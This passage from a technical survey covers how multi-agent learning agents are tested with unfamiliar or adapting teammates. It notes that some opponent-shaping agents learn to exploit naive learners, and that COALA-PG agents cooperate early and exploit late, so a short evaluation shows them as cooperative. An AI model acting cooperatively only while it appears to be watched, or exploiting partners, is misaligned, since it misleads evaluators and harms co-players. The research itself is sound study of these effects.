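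Large payoffs dominate these totals, as they do a plain average. To correct for this, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, divide the team's score with each teammate by the best score known to be possible with that teammate. This best-response-normalised return is

J(π, t) / J(BR(t), t),

where J is the team's expected score, π is the focal agent's policy, t is the teammate and BR(t) is the best response to it. In this invented example, two agents each play with a strong and a weak teammate.

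| | With the strong teammate | With the weak teammate | Average score | Average normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best known score | 200 | 20 | – | – |
| Agent X | 180 | 10 | 95 | 0.70 |
| Agent Y | 140 | 16 | 78 | 0.75 |

X reaches 90% of the best known score with the strong teammate and 50% with the weak one. Y reaches 70% and 80% respectively. X ranks first on raw scores, but Y ranks first on normalised return.

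The measure is closely related to adaptive regret but is a ratio instead of a difference. Frozen teammates make the comparison practical because a researcher can rerun them as often as needed. Exact best responses are still too hard to compute in most of these games, so researchers usually train a separate agent with each teammate and use its score as an estimate. The estimate is too low if that agent learns badly. If the best possible score with the weak teammate is really 40, the correct averages are 0.575 for X and 0.55 for Y, and X should have ranked first.

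Researchers also use a cross-play table, which lists the score of every pairing, to check whether a set of teammates is varied enough. Each row is a teammate, and each column is an agent trained as a best response to one of those teammates. If the agent trained with teammate A scores 20 with A and 2 with B, and the agent trained with B scores 2 with A and 20 with B, a newcomer needs to behave differently with each teammate. If both agents score 20 with both teammates, the second teammate adds little to the test.

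### Where the test teammates come from

The simplest test teammates follow hand-written rules. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for such tests, includes several for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes. One specialises in bringing onions to the pots. A researcher knows exactly what such a teammate does, but has to write new rules for every game. *Making Friends on the Fly*, by Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, instead used teammates from a variety of independent developers, with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game and 7 in simulated robot soccer. This is close to the situation Stone and colleagues had in mind. Nobody had designed these teammates to resemble one another, but they were similar enough that the focal agent adapted quickly by reusing what it had learned with earlier teammates.

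Training the teammates separately takes less work. Because results vary with the random seed, repeating the same training with different seeds can produce a pool of different teammates. Fictitious co-play (FCP) trains the focal agent with such a pool, including copies saved partway through training as less skilled partners. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that self-play agents often resemble the partners a focal agent trained with, so a test that uses them can overstate how well the agent works with unfamiliar teammates.

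Other methods deliberately make the teammates different from one another. BRDiv trains each teammate together with its own best response, and rewards high scores within these pairs and low scores across them. However, a teammate can lower its scores with strangers by sabotaging the game when its partner does something unexpected. CoMeDi, a related method, reduces this risk by also training teammates to cooperate from situations that arise when two conventions are mixed.

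ZSC-Eval creates varied teammates by varying their rewards. During training, one agent receives the game's normal reward plus bonuses or penalties for particular events, while its partner receives only the normal reward. The first agent becomes a candidate teammate for the test, and its partner serves as an approximate best response. Two teammates can behave differently and still have the same best response, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues choose candidates whose best responses differ. They count how often each event occurs when a best response plays, and build a table of similarities from these counts. They look for the set of candidates whose table has the highest determinant, which is zero if two of the responses have identical counts.

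To check the result, they ranked five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens by how well the trained agents played with people, then compared this ranking with the rankings from three kinds of artificial partner. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Models fitted to human play | 0.90 | 0.60 |
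| Agents trained in self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The ZSC-Eval partners did at least as well as the alternatives in both kitchens. The evidence is thin, however, because the ranking has only five methods, and swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90.

The toolkit also showed that some popular tests hardly distinguish between methods. In two standard kitchens, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, even agents trained only in self-play did well with unfamiliar partners. In general, the methods reached a smaller share of the best known score with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. Raw scores can hide this weakness, because a skilled partner tends to raise the team's score whichever agent it plays with.

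### Models of human players

Testing with people is expensive and hard to reproduce. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for human players of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints about what to play. The highest score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes scores 0.

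Dizdarević and colleagues trained networks to predict each player's next move, using 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online community. Such imitators play poorly in situations that the records don't cover. Teams of three imitators scored 0 in about 71% of their games. The researchers then trained the imitators further with reinforcement learning, penalising them for departing from their original move probabilities. This cut the share of zero scores to about 0.3%. In two-player games, the retrained networks still predicted 63% of human moves correctly, compared with 66% and 71% for the imitators they came from.

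The stand-ins are not public, so that entrants can't train on them. Each entrant registers in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games with the stand-ins through an online interface. Entrants can train on a public set of 3,079 human games.

In the two-player game, the best initial entry averaged 21.04. It used off-belief learning, a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions, without any human data. An agent trained as a best response to an imitator of the public games averaged 19.41, and FCP averaged 14.01. The imitator averaged only 2.12, even though it predicted human moves better than any other entry. When the best-response method used an imitator trained on the full collection instead of the public games, its average rose to 22.59, about what the stand-ins averaged with one another.

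All the recorded games came from players who follow the same broad family of conventions, so the stand-ins represent one community's way of playing. Dizdarević and colleagues also note that they have not yet tested the stand-ins by having them play with people.

### The same budget for every method

A method can look better than its rivals because its inventors tuned it more carefully or trained it for longer. In the MALT tournament, for example, RVσ(t) did very poorly until Zawadzki and colleagues changed its settings by hand. To address this problem, the JaxAHT team compared several kinds of ad hoc teamwork method under controlled computing budgets. The team describes its benchmark study as the first to do this.

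They used five tasks. Two were versions of level-based foraging, in which agents on a grid collect food that they may have to pick up together. Two were the Overcooked kitchens Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and the last was a small version of Hanabi. All the tasks had teammates with hand-written rules and teammates trained by four algorithms, including BRDiv and CoMeDi. Overcooked and foraging also had teammates derived from human play. For foraging, they collected 1,299 games from 180 participants.

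One part of the study compared three ways of training a focal agent with a given set of teammates. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, has no separate model of the teammate. LIAM and MeLIBA add a model that learns to summarise the teammate's behaviour from the history of play, and they feed this summary into the agent's policy. The other part compared seven methods that also produce the training teammates, including FCP, BRDiv, CoMeDi and ROTATE. ROTATE keeps generating teammates that the current focal agent handles badly.

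For each method and task, the procedure was:

1. Try 140 combinations of settings, or all of them if there are fewer. FCP had only 90.
2. Choose the combination with the best normalised return on a set of validation teammates, which appear in neither the training nor the final test.
3. Train again with a fixed budget: 30 million steps for each of the three focal-agent methods, and 195 million for each of the seven that also produce teammates. Both budgets double for Coordination Ring, where agents learn more slowly.
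4. Repeat the training with five random seeds and report 95% confidence intervals.

The separate validation teammates matter because the best of 140 results is partly luck. Choosing settings by their final test scores would have given each method the settings that happened to suit the test teammates.

This much tuning was possible because the library is fast. The team estimates that training LIAM 300 times would take about 202 hours with older software on the same graphics card, compared with 126 minutes in JaxAHT.

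The same method could do well or badly depending on its settings. With every method tuned, none was best on all five tasks. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had similarly found no clear winner among older algorithms. ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one task. FCP's good results were surprising because its limitations had motivated several of the later methods. The team suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled computing budgets less strictly.

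The controls have gaps. The tuning runs were shorter than the final ones (about a quarter as long for the focal-agent methods), so the chosen settings may not be the best for longer training. The validation teammates also came from the same four algorithms as many of the test teammates, so tuning could favour settings that suit those kinds of teammates. In addition, methods such as BRDiv and CoMeDi train their focal agents with agents closely related to those in the test.

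### When it helps to model the teammate

Explicit teammate models helped only in Overcooked. MeLIBA did substantially better than PPO in both kitchens, and LIAM did better than PPO in Cramped Room. In foraging, the three methods performed about equally. In the small version of Hanabi, LIAM and MeLIBA did much worse than PPO.

The JaxAHT team's explanation is that Overcooked divides the work into roles. The focal agent should deliver dishes if its teammate brings onions, and bring onions if its teammate delivers, so its best response changes sharply with the teammate. In the other games, PPO may learn enough about its teammate without a separate model, because its network has a memory of the game so far. Training the network to predict the teammate as well could then interfere with learning to score. The team formed this hypothesis after seeing the results, and the only two tasks with strong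 roles were both versions of Overcooked.

### When an agent beats the best response

To estimate the best possible score with each teammate, the researchers trained a PPO agent with that teammate alone for 10 million steps. They then paired each teammate with all of these agents and took its highest score. For some foraging teammates, they could write an optimal partner by hand.

Even so, some agents in the benchmark scored higher with a teammate than that teammate's supposed best response did. The researchers think that training with many different teammates taught those agents skills that an agent training with a single difficult partner never learned.

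The team responded by raising each estimate to the highest score that any agent had reached. This keeps normalised returns at or below 1, but makes them depend on which agents have been entered. If a new method sets a record with one teammate, every earlier method's normalised return with that teammate falls, and the ranking can change, as in the example of X and Y. The correction also misses cases where every agent so far has done badly. The estimates are probably least reliable for the teammates that are hardest to learn with, which are also the most important for testing adaptation. The problem also affects BRDiv and some other training methods, which use estimated best responses to decide which teammates to create.

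### A test of learning from context

An agent with a fixed network can still adapt by using the record of recent play as input. This is called in-context learning, and it has worked well in single-agent tasks. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether it also works with unfamiliar teammates. The paper's benchmark, ICRL4AHT, uses a harder version of Overcooked in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen, the recipe changes after each delivery, and wrong deliveries reduce the score.

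They tested two main methods. Algorithm Distillation (AD) trains a network on records of other agents learning the game, so that it may learn how to improve from one episode to the next. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learns to predict an expert's action from a record of play. The training records covered 80 teammates, all trained by reinforcement learning. The test teammates followed hand-written rules and came from four families, ranging from nearly passive to almost self-sufficient.

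The benchmark has two tracks. The teammate track uses the same kitchens as in training and changes only the teammates, while the layout track changes both. The table gives average scores, including for an agent that acts at random and for AMAGO, a method that Jing and colleagues adapted to maximise reward directly.

| | AD | DPT | AMAGO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate track | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
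| Layout track | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

On these averages, the trained agents look no better than random play with new teammates, and worse in new kitchens. But one kitchen considerably lowers their averages on the teammate track. In that kitchen, AD averaged −7.9 and DPT −15.9, while random play scored 0. Over the other five kitchens, AD averaged 11.3, DPT 12.0 and random play 8.9.

In four of those five, the score depended almost entirely on the teammate. With the most self-sufficient family, AD and DPT both scored 40, and random play scored between 35 and 40. With the two least helpful families, AD and DPT scored exactly 0, which could mean that they failed to adapt or that no partner could have done much better. Jing and colleagues report raw scores, and best-response estimates would help to show which explanation is right.

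The stronger evidence against in-context learning is that scores stayed flat over 100 episodes. An agent that was working out how to play with its teammate should have improved from one episode to the next. Extending the agent's record of play from 250 steps (two and a half episodes) to 2,000 (twenty episodes) did not consistently help. Larger networks helped only a little, and giving the agent its teammate's past actions had mixed effects.

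### Groups with several newcomers

Stone and colleagues' procedure replaces one member of a team, but a designer may supply several. For example, a company's self-driving cars share the road with those of other companies. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) use a small game to show why it may not be enough to supply copies of an agent that does well as the only newcomer. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Agents that the designer did not supply choose 1 with probability 1/3.

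- If the designer controls one agent that chooses 1 with probability p, the team wins with probability p · (2/3)² + (1 − p) · 2 · (1/3) · (2/3). This is 4/9 for every p, so the agent has nothing to learn.
- If the designer controls two copies of the same agent, the team wins with probability (1/3) · (1 − p)² + (2/3) · 2p(1 − p). The best value of p is 1/3, which again gives 4/9.
- If one controlled agent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the outsider chooses 0, which has probability 2/3.

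Wang, Durugkar and colleagues ran their experiments in a predator-prey game and four battles from the computer game StarCraft II. The outside teammates came from teams trained by five different learning algorithms and had stopped learning before the test. The researchers trained their own agents together, in groups of varying size, and gave them a model of their teammates. In three of the five tasks, these agents reached higher final scores than the alternatives, including copies of an agent trained as the only newcomer. Scores fell when the outsiders came from new training runs of the same five algorithms with different random seeds. The agents with a teammate model still did better than similar agents without one, clearly so in three tasks.

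*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to groups whose members have different interests. It combines a game world with a "background population" of trained co-players. The agents being tested can practise in the world but never meet the background population before the test, and no agent learns during the test. In one world, agents earn reward by picking berries, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Each agent earns more by picking berries while the others clean.

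Some tests place a few focal agents among a majority of strangers to see whether they can adapt to the strangers' conventions, while others place a few strangers among a majority of focal agents to see whether the focal agents keep cooperating. The score is the focal agents' average reward. The whole group's total reward would not work across the suite because it is always zero in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The strangers' reward can also be measured to show whether the focal agents do well at the strangers' expense.

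Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often did worse with strangers than agents trained to maximise their own, so success in training did not reliably predict success in a mixed group. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite from about 80 test situations to more than 250, in over 50 worlds, and added games in which players have different roles.

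### What freezing leaves out

All these tests measure how well an agent adapts to unfamiliar teammates, but not how well it does when those teammates are adapting too. Some recent work builds this restriction into the problem definition. For example, *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams* (Nigam, 2026) assumes that each teammate follows a fixed policy unknown to the focal agent. The teammates are then in effect part of the environment, and finding the best policy for a given team becomes a single-agent problem.

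Freezing a teammate can change what counts as good play. In the earlier coordination game, matching on A gives a payoff of 2 and matching on B gives 1. If a researcher freezes a teammate that has settled on B, the best response is to play B, which gives 1 per round and a normalised return of 1. Any attempt to teach the teammate A would lower the agent's score. If the teammate is still using fictitious play, however, the focal agent can bring it over to A, so in a long enough game an agent that stays with B gets only about half of the possible return.

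A frozen network can still respond to its partner. The Hanabi stand-ins base their moves on the whole history of the game, so an unexpected move from a partner can change how they play from then on. This covers some of the ways people react within a game, but the stand-ins retain nothing about a partner from one game to the next.

Jing and colleagues deliberately froze their teammates. If both sides adapt, a score might rise because the teammate is learning about the focal agent, and the researcher can't easily tell which side's learning caused the improvement. Frozen teammates also make results comparable over time, because someone who enters the Hanabi challenge years from now can be tested with exactly the same teammates as the first entrants.

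Tests can be repeatable even if the teammates learn, since a researcher can restart a learning algorithm from the same state before every game, as the tournaments did. The practical obstacle is that some algorithms learn slowly. Fictitious play can change its behaviour within a few rounds, whereas JaxAHT trained each of its best responses for 10 million steps. A run of 100 episodes in ICRL4AHT lasts only 10,000 steps, so a deep-learning teammate of that kind might hardly change during it.

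## Tests with co-players that keep adapting

Co-players with frozen policies can react within an episode, but they carry nothing over to the next one. Co-players that learn also update their policies between episodes, so the focal agent's behaviour in one episode can affect all later ones.

### Partners that know several conventions

An agent that trains with teammates who each stick to one convention learns to follow. It may then settle for a poor convention even when its partner could have followed its lead to a better one. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) presents a test for this problem.

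Suppose a teammate knows two conventions, worth 1 and 3 points, but not the best one, worth 4. If the teammate opens with the convention worth 1, an agent that only follows gets 1 point, and an agent that insists on the best convention gets nothing. A better agent tries for 4, notices that the teammate can't follow, and then tries for 3. If the teammate is rigid and knows only the convention worth 1, the agent has to give up both attempts quickly.

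To make their test partners, Sriraman and colleagues first wrote simple policies by hand, each of which always follows one convention. They then trained adaptive partners as best responses to different subsets of these policies. Each adaptive partner can follow the conventions in its subset, but its training gave it no incentive to learn the others. During the test, it reacts to the other agent, but its policy stays fixed.

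The ConventionPlay agent trains with rigid and adaptive partners, which come from a separate set of learned policies. Sriraman and colleagues limit what each adaptive partner can do by picking one policy as a ceiling and leaving out any policy that scores higher than it in self-play.

The agents play a repeated matrix game, in which they have to choose matching actions, and a rendezvous game, in which they have to meet at one of several landmarks. The score, a version of the best-response-normalised return, is the team's result as a percentage of the best result that any policy following one of the partner's conventions could reach. The three baselines are a best response to the rigid policies alone; FCP, which here means training with rigid policies that sometimes act at random; and SyKLRBR, which trains a series of agents to respond to the agents before them. The table shows the results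 when some conventions are worth more than others.

| | Matrix game, rigid partners | Matrix game, adaptive partners | Matrix game, self-play | Rendezvous, rigid partners | Rendezvous, adaptive partners | Rendezvous, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 47.8 | 65.4 | 70.6 | 92.6 | 78.5 | 59.1 |
| FCP | 47.3 | 64.4 | 79.3 | 94.4 | 74.2 | 49.5 |
| SyKLRBR | 41.7 | 59.1 | 91.7 | 94.3 | 81.1 | 63.9 |
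| ConventionPlay | 59.7 | 75.2 | 60.4 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 65.4 |

With adaptive partners, ConventionPlay outscores the best baseline by about 10 points in the matrix game and 8 in the rendezvous game. When all conventions are worth the same, there is nothing to gain by leading a partner, and the advantage shrinks to under 3 points in the matrix game and disappears in the rendezvous game.

ConventionPlay also has the lowest self-play score in the matrix game, where SyKLRBR has the highest. Two ConventionPlay agents may both try to lead, since neither has trained with a partner that also tries to lead. A self-play test would have ranked the four methods almost in reverse.

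The results come from only three random seeds. The test somewhat favours ConventionPlay, because Sriraman and colleagues built the adaptive test partners in much the same way as its training partners. An adaptive partner built by another laboratory might signal its abilities quite differently.

### Allowing for the co-player's next update

A naive learner treats the co-player's policy as fixed and changes its own policy in whichever direction currently raises its payoff. In opponent shaping, the agent also considers how its behaviour will change what the co-player learns, much as a planner does with a no-regret learner. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the best-known method.

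Let θ1 and θ2 be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and V1 and V2 their expected payoffs. LOLA assumes that the co-player is a naive learner, which will change θ2 by η · ∂V2/∂θ2. With one number per agent, LOLA's own update is

θ1 ← θ1 + δ · ∂V1/∂θ1 + δη · (∂V1/∂θ2) · (∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2),

where δ is LOLA's step size and η is the co-player's. The first added term is the naive update. In the second, ∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2 measures how a change in the focal agent's policy alters the co-player's next step, and ∂V1/∂θ2 measures what that step is worth to the focal agent.

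In the game of Ups and Downs, let p be the focal agent's probability of Up and q the co-player's probability of Left. The expected payoffs are V1 = 4 − p − 2q and V2 = q + 2p − 3pq. A naive focal agent follows only its own gradient, ∂V1/∂p = −1, so it moves towards Down. LOLA also accounts for its effect on the co-player's next step by adding η · (−2) · (−3), where η is the co-player's step size, so it changes p in proportion to −1 + 6η. If η is above 1/6, LOLA moves towards Up, which shifts the co-player's next step towards Right. If η is below 1/6, this shift raises V1 by less than playing Up lowers it, so LOLA moves towards Down as well.

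Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1, mutual defection gives each −2, and a lone defector gets 0 while the other agent gets −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.99, close to the score for constant defection. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.04, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54.

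LOLA played in a round robin with Q-learning, JAL, WoLF-PHC and a version of WoLF-PHC with a constant step size, none of which learns exactly as LOLA assumes. LOLA had the highest average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies.

LOLA requires access to the co-player's policy, payoffs and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues also tried a version that estimates the policy from the co-player's actions. They tested both versions in the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins of two colours. Each agent is assigned a colour and loses 2 points when the other agent takes a coin of that colour. Pairs of LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had full access to each other's policies, and about 60% of the time when they had to estimate them.

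### Learning to shape over many episodes

LOLA looks only one update ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the co-player's whole course of learning as one long game. Each move in this game is the choice of a policy for the next episode, and the reward is what the policy earns in that episode. The paper's agent, M-FOS, learns by trial and error which sequence of policies earns the most across 100 of the co-player's updates. It needs no formula for how the co-player learns, although in matrix games it receives the co-player's current policy as input.

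Each row of the table gives one algorithm's average payoff against each co-player in the same prisoner's dilemma. M-MAML learns a good starting policy and then updates it naively.

| | Against naive learner | Against LOLA | Against M-MAML | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.52 | −1.28 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.09 | −1.04 | −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −1.25 | −1.15 | −1.17 | −1.86 |
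| M-FOS | −0.51 | −0.73 | −0.67 | −1.01 |

M-FOS scores above the mutual-cooperation payoff against every co-player except itself. The naive learner scores −2.14 against it, which is even below the security level of −2 that the learner could guarantee by always defecting. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then alternates between defection and a milder form of exploitation, and the learner keeps adapting too late.

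M-FOS trained against each rival in the table, so these scores don't measure how well it does with unfamiliar co-players. The scores also depend on how it trained. Lu and colleagues used two optimisation methods and reported the better result for each pairing. With a genetic algorithm, M-FOS earned −0.73 against LOLA, and LOLA earned −2.09. With PPO, M-FOS earned −1.03 and LOLA earned −1.02, close to plain cooperation.

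The training partner also affects what an agent learns. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS commonly learns to exploit when it trains against naive learners and to reciprocate when two copies train together. Agents listed as "M-FOS" in a tournament table can therefore behave quite differently.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduces COALA-PG, a method that doesn't need to see the co-player's policy. A single network with a long memory plays through many episodes and can observe how the co-player changes. Learners usually update on a batch of games played in parallel, and the method also accounts for this. In a batch of 100 games, one action has only a small effect on the update, but the update then changes play in all 100 games. COALA-PG therefore credits the action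 with later payoffs from the whole batch.

COALA-PG agents trained only against naive learners learned to exploit them. When the training group also included other COALA-PG agents, they cooperated with one another and still exploited the naive learners, without being told which kind they faced. When the group had no naive learners, they failed to cooperate. Exploiting naive learners gives an agent a reason to move away from constant defection, and meeting other COALA-PG agents then makes exploitation unprofitable.

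When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with M-FOS's update rule, the whole group defected. They attribute this to M-FOS giving too much weight to the current episode. Lu and colleagues had obtained cooperation with M-FOS, but they used much simpler policies and exact payoffs. The same rule can therefore pass or fail depending on the network and on how noisy the payoffs are.

A naive learner can be exploited and still do better than it would with another partner. In a two-player version of the river-cleaning game from Melting Pot, naive learners did more of the cleaning than COALA-PG agents. But they earned more with COALA-PG agents than with the other shapers, because the river was cleaner and the two players spent less time disabling each other.

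A more recent method, Advantage Alignment, changes how an agent values each action. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour. For two agents, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the modified advantage at time t as

A1(t) + βγ · [Σ γ^(t−k) · A1(k)] · A2(t), summing over earlier times k,

where A1 and A2 are the two agents' advantages, γ discounts distant events and β sets the strength of the shaping. If things have gone better than expected for the focal agent, the bracket is positive and the agent favours actions that help its co-player. If they have gone worse, it favours actions that hurt the co-player. The formula thus produces a kind of reciprocity, and it extends to groups of more than two.

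DUOS, the winner of the 2026 tournament by Lee and colleagues, learns an update rule in advance and keeps it fixed during play. In training, 40% of its co-players are copies of itself, 40% are naive learners, and the rest almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Later training rounds add opponents trained to exploit the current rule. When two copies meet in training, each is rewarded with the average of their payoffs, so neither gains by exploiting the other. This may help explain why DUOS came first in self-play.

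### When the assumed learning rule is wrong

LOLA updates as if its co-player were a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. They still cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma but do badly in Chicken. In Lu and colleagues' version, an agent that dares while the other yields gets 1, the one that yields gets −1, and both get −100 if they crash. LOLA gets 0.94 against a naive learner because it dares and the learner yields. Two LOLA agents average −85.96 because each acts as if the other will yield.

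Meulemans and colleagues explain why LOLA's false assumption that its co-player is a naive learner can be harmless in the prisoner's dilemma. LOLA starts from the co-player's current policy and simulates only one or a few naive updates, so the simulated co-player still resembles the real one. With many simulated updates, it differs more from the real one and seems easy to exploit. Both LOLA agents then try to exploit each other and earn little.

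One fix is to assume that the co-player is also a LOLA agent. Foerster and colleagues tried this in the prisoner's dilemma, and the agent that made this assumption earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than the −1.04 that another LOLA agent would have earned. They took this as a sign that LOLA was hard to exploit, but left open whether a broader search could find a way. M-FOS later exploited LOLA using a genetic algorithm.

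In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when each agent models the other as a shaper that models it in turn, and so on. In one simple game, they measured the inconsistency between the agents' updates. With an assumed learning rate of 0.1, going from one level of modelling to six reduced the inconsistency from 0.08 to 0.000002. With a rate of 1, the same change increased it from 128 to 131,072.

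COLA trains a network to find mutually consistent updates directly, and it converges over a wider range of learning rates than LOLA. In the prisoner's dilemma, it did not find tit-for-tat but found policies with a nearly optimal total payoff. COLA's updates are consistent only if the co-player also uses COLA, so in a mixed group its assumption about the co-player is false, as LOLA's is.

### Agents that react and update

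The two kinds of change can occur in the same agent. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained networks with memory to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple policies with random settings. The networks learned to identify the kind of co-player they faced and to adapt within the episode.

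This ability made them exploitable. Weis and colleagues froze one such network and trained a new agent against it. The frozen network still reacted to the new agent, which learned to steer those reactions towards unfair cooperation. Mutual cooperation in this game gave a reward of 1 per round. The new agent received about 0.9 with one training method and about 1.25 with another, called A2C.

Two agents that had learned to exploit in this way both moved towards cooperation when they trained against each other. An exploiter can therefore look more successful against a frozen co-player than against one that keeps updating. Some A2C pairs, however, later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

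Having to identify the co-player mattered. Networks that received its identity at the start of each episode ended up defecting, as did those that trained without the simple policies.

### People as co-players

People also react and update, but nobody can write down their learning rule or restart them from the same state. Unlike the Hanabi stand-ins, people remember earlier games. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports a study in which 119 participants played a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, deadlines and bonuses for fast delivery.

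The study tested an agent called TALENTS. Before the test, a network learns to summarise styles of play from recorded games between artificial agents, and a clustering method groups these styles into types. The agent then trains with simulated partners of each type. During a game with a new partner, it does the following at every step:

1. It predicts the partner's next action under each type.
2. It compares the predictions with what the partner actually does and shifts weight towards the types that predicted well.
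3. It takes a fixed share of all the weight, here 40%, and spreads it evenly over the types.
4. It acts as it learned to act with the type that has the most weight.

The third step keeps the agent from becoming too certain. With four types, for example, each type keeps a weight of at least 0.1 even after minutes of bad predictions, so its weight can rise quickly if the partner changes style. To test this, the researchers replaced an artificial partner with a different one halfway through an episode. A version of the agent without the third step did not detect the change and earned less in the second half.

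The method has a regret guarantee, which compares the agent with the best sequence of types that switches a limited number of times. But the loss is the error in predicting the partner's actions, so the guarantee doesn't directly limit how many points the team might lose. Like external regret, it also treats those actions as fixed, although the partner may have been reacting to the agent.

Each participant played three four-minute rounds, one with TALENTS and one with each of two baselines, in random order. One baseline was a best response to a population of trained agents. The other, GAMMA, also trained with simulated partners but did not sort them into types. Each participant played all three rounds in the same kitchen, one of three, and rated each partner on seven-point scales.

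Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either baseline (F(2, 166) = 5.76, p = 0.003). Participants also rated it significantly above the best-response agent for team fluency (F(2, 122) = 4.31, p = 0.02) and trust (F(2, 122) = 3.23, p = 0.04). The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks, which left about 86 people in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings, judging by the second number in each bracket and assuming the standard form of the test. Under the same assumption, the choice of agent explains a modest share, about 6%, of the variation between a participant's own rounds, leaving aside any differences in its effect between kitchens.

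People get better at the game from one round to the next, and the random order spreads this improvement evenly over the three agents. Within a round, though, the study can't separate TALENTS's adaptation to people from their adaptation to it, which may not matter for choosing a partner. The same difficulty led Jing and colleagues to freeze their teammates.

The researchers also had to slow the agents down. The game allows ten actions a second, but people manage only three or four. At full speed, an agent might have raised the score by doing more of the work itself.

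### Learning speed and the length of the test

In the game of Ups and Downs, suppose a naive co-player starts by always playing Left. If the focal agent always plays Down, the co-player keeps playing Left and the focal agent earns 2 per round. If the focal agent always plays Up, the co-player lowers its probability of Left by 2η after every update. The focal agent then earns 1 per round at first and 3 once the co-player has switched to Right. The table shows the focal agent's approximate average payoff.

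| | η = 0.01, 100 updates | η = 0.001, 100 updates | η = 0.001, 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Up | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Always Down | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The co-player uses the same learning rule throughout, yet the ranking reverses when it learns ten times more slowly, and reverses again when the test is ten times longer. A benchmark that reports only the name of the co-player's algorithm leaves out its learning speed and the length of the test, either of which can change the ranking.

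Lu and colleagues found similar effects in experiments. They trained M-FOS against the naive learner, which takes only one small step at a time, and against a quicker co-player that sees M-FOS's next policy and immediately plays almost the best response to it. M-FOS earned −0.51 against the naive learner and −0.71 against the quicker co-player, so part of what it gained from the naive learner came from that learner's slowness.

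In Chicken, the first agent to commit can gain an advantage. LOLA starts to dare after a single update. M-FOS normally starts from a random policy, so it then has to yield and earns −0.94. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its starting policy too, it earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5.

The length of the test can affect whether the focal agent appears cooperative. Against naive learners, COALA-PG agents rarely defect in the early episodes, then exploit the resulting cooperation towards the end. An evaluator who stopped halfway would see a cooperative partner. Reporting payoffs for each stage of play, as well as the overall average, would reveal the change.

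These tests are also hard to repeat. When both sides learn, a small early difference can lead to a different outcome, as in the A2C pairs that cooperated under some random seeds and defected under others. Exact calculations give more stable results. Lu and colleagues' scores for LOLA and the naive learner, −1.30 and −1.52, are within 0.02 of those Foerster and colleagues reported five years earlier. Researchers can reuse the design of a test with people, but they can't repeat it exactly because a participant who has already played is no longer the same co-player.

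## Tests of language-model agents in mixed groups

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. A language-model agent is one set up to act, for example by sending messages, running programs or choosing moves in a game. Because it reads the rules as text, it can join a game without being trained for that game or for the partners in it.

### In what sense these agents learn

A language-model agent adapts mainly through its context, all the text the model reads before it acts. The context can hold instructions, messages from co-players, the record of earlier rounds and the agent's own notes. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the context lists both agents' choices and the payoff for every earlier round, so by round 100 the agent reads 99 entries.

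What an agent does with that record depends on how its developer trained it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured how often 25 models cooperated right after their co-player cooperated or defected. The table shows the results for four of them.

| | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
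| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
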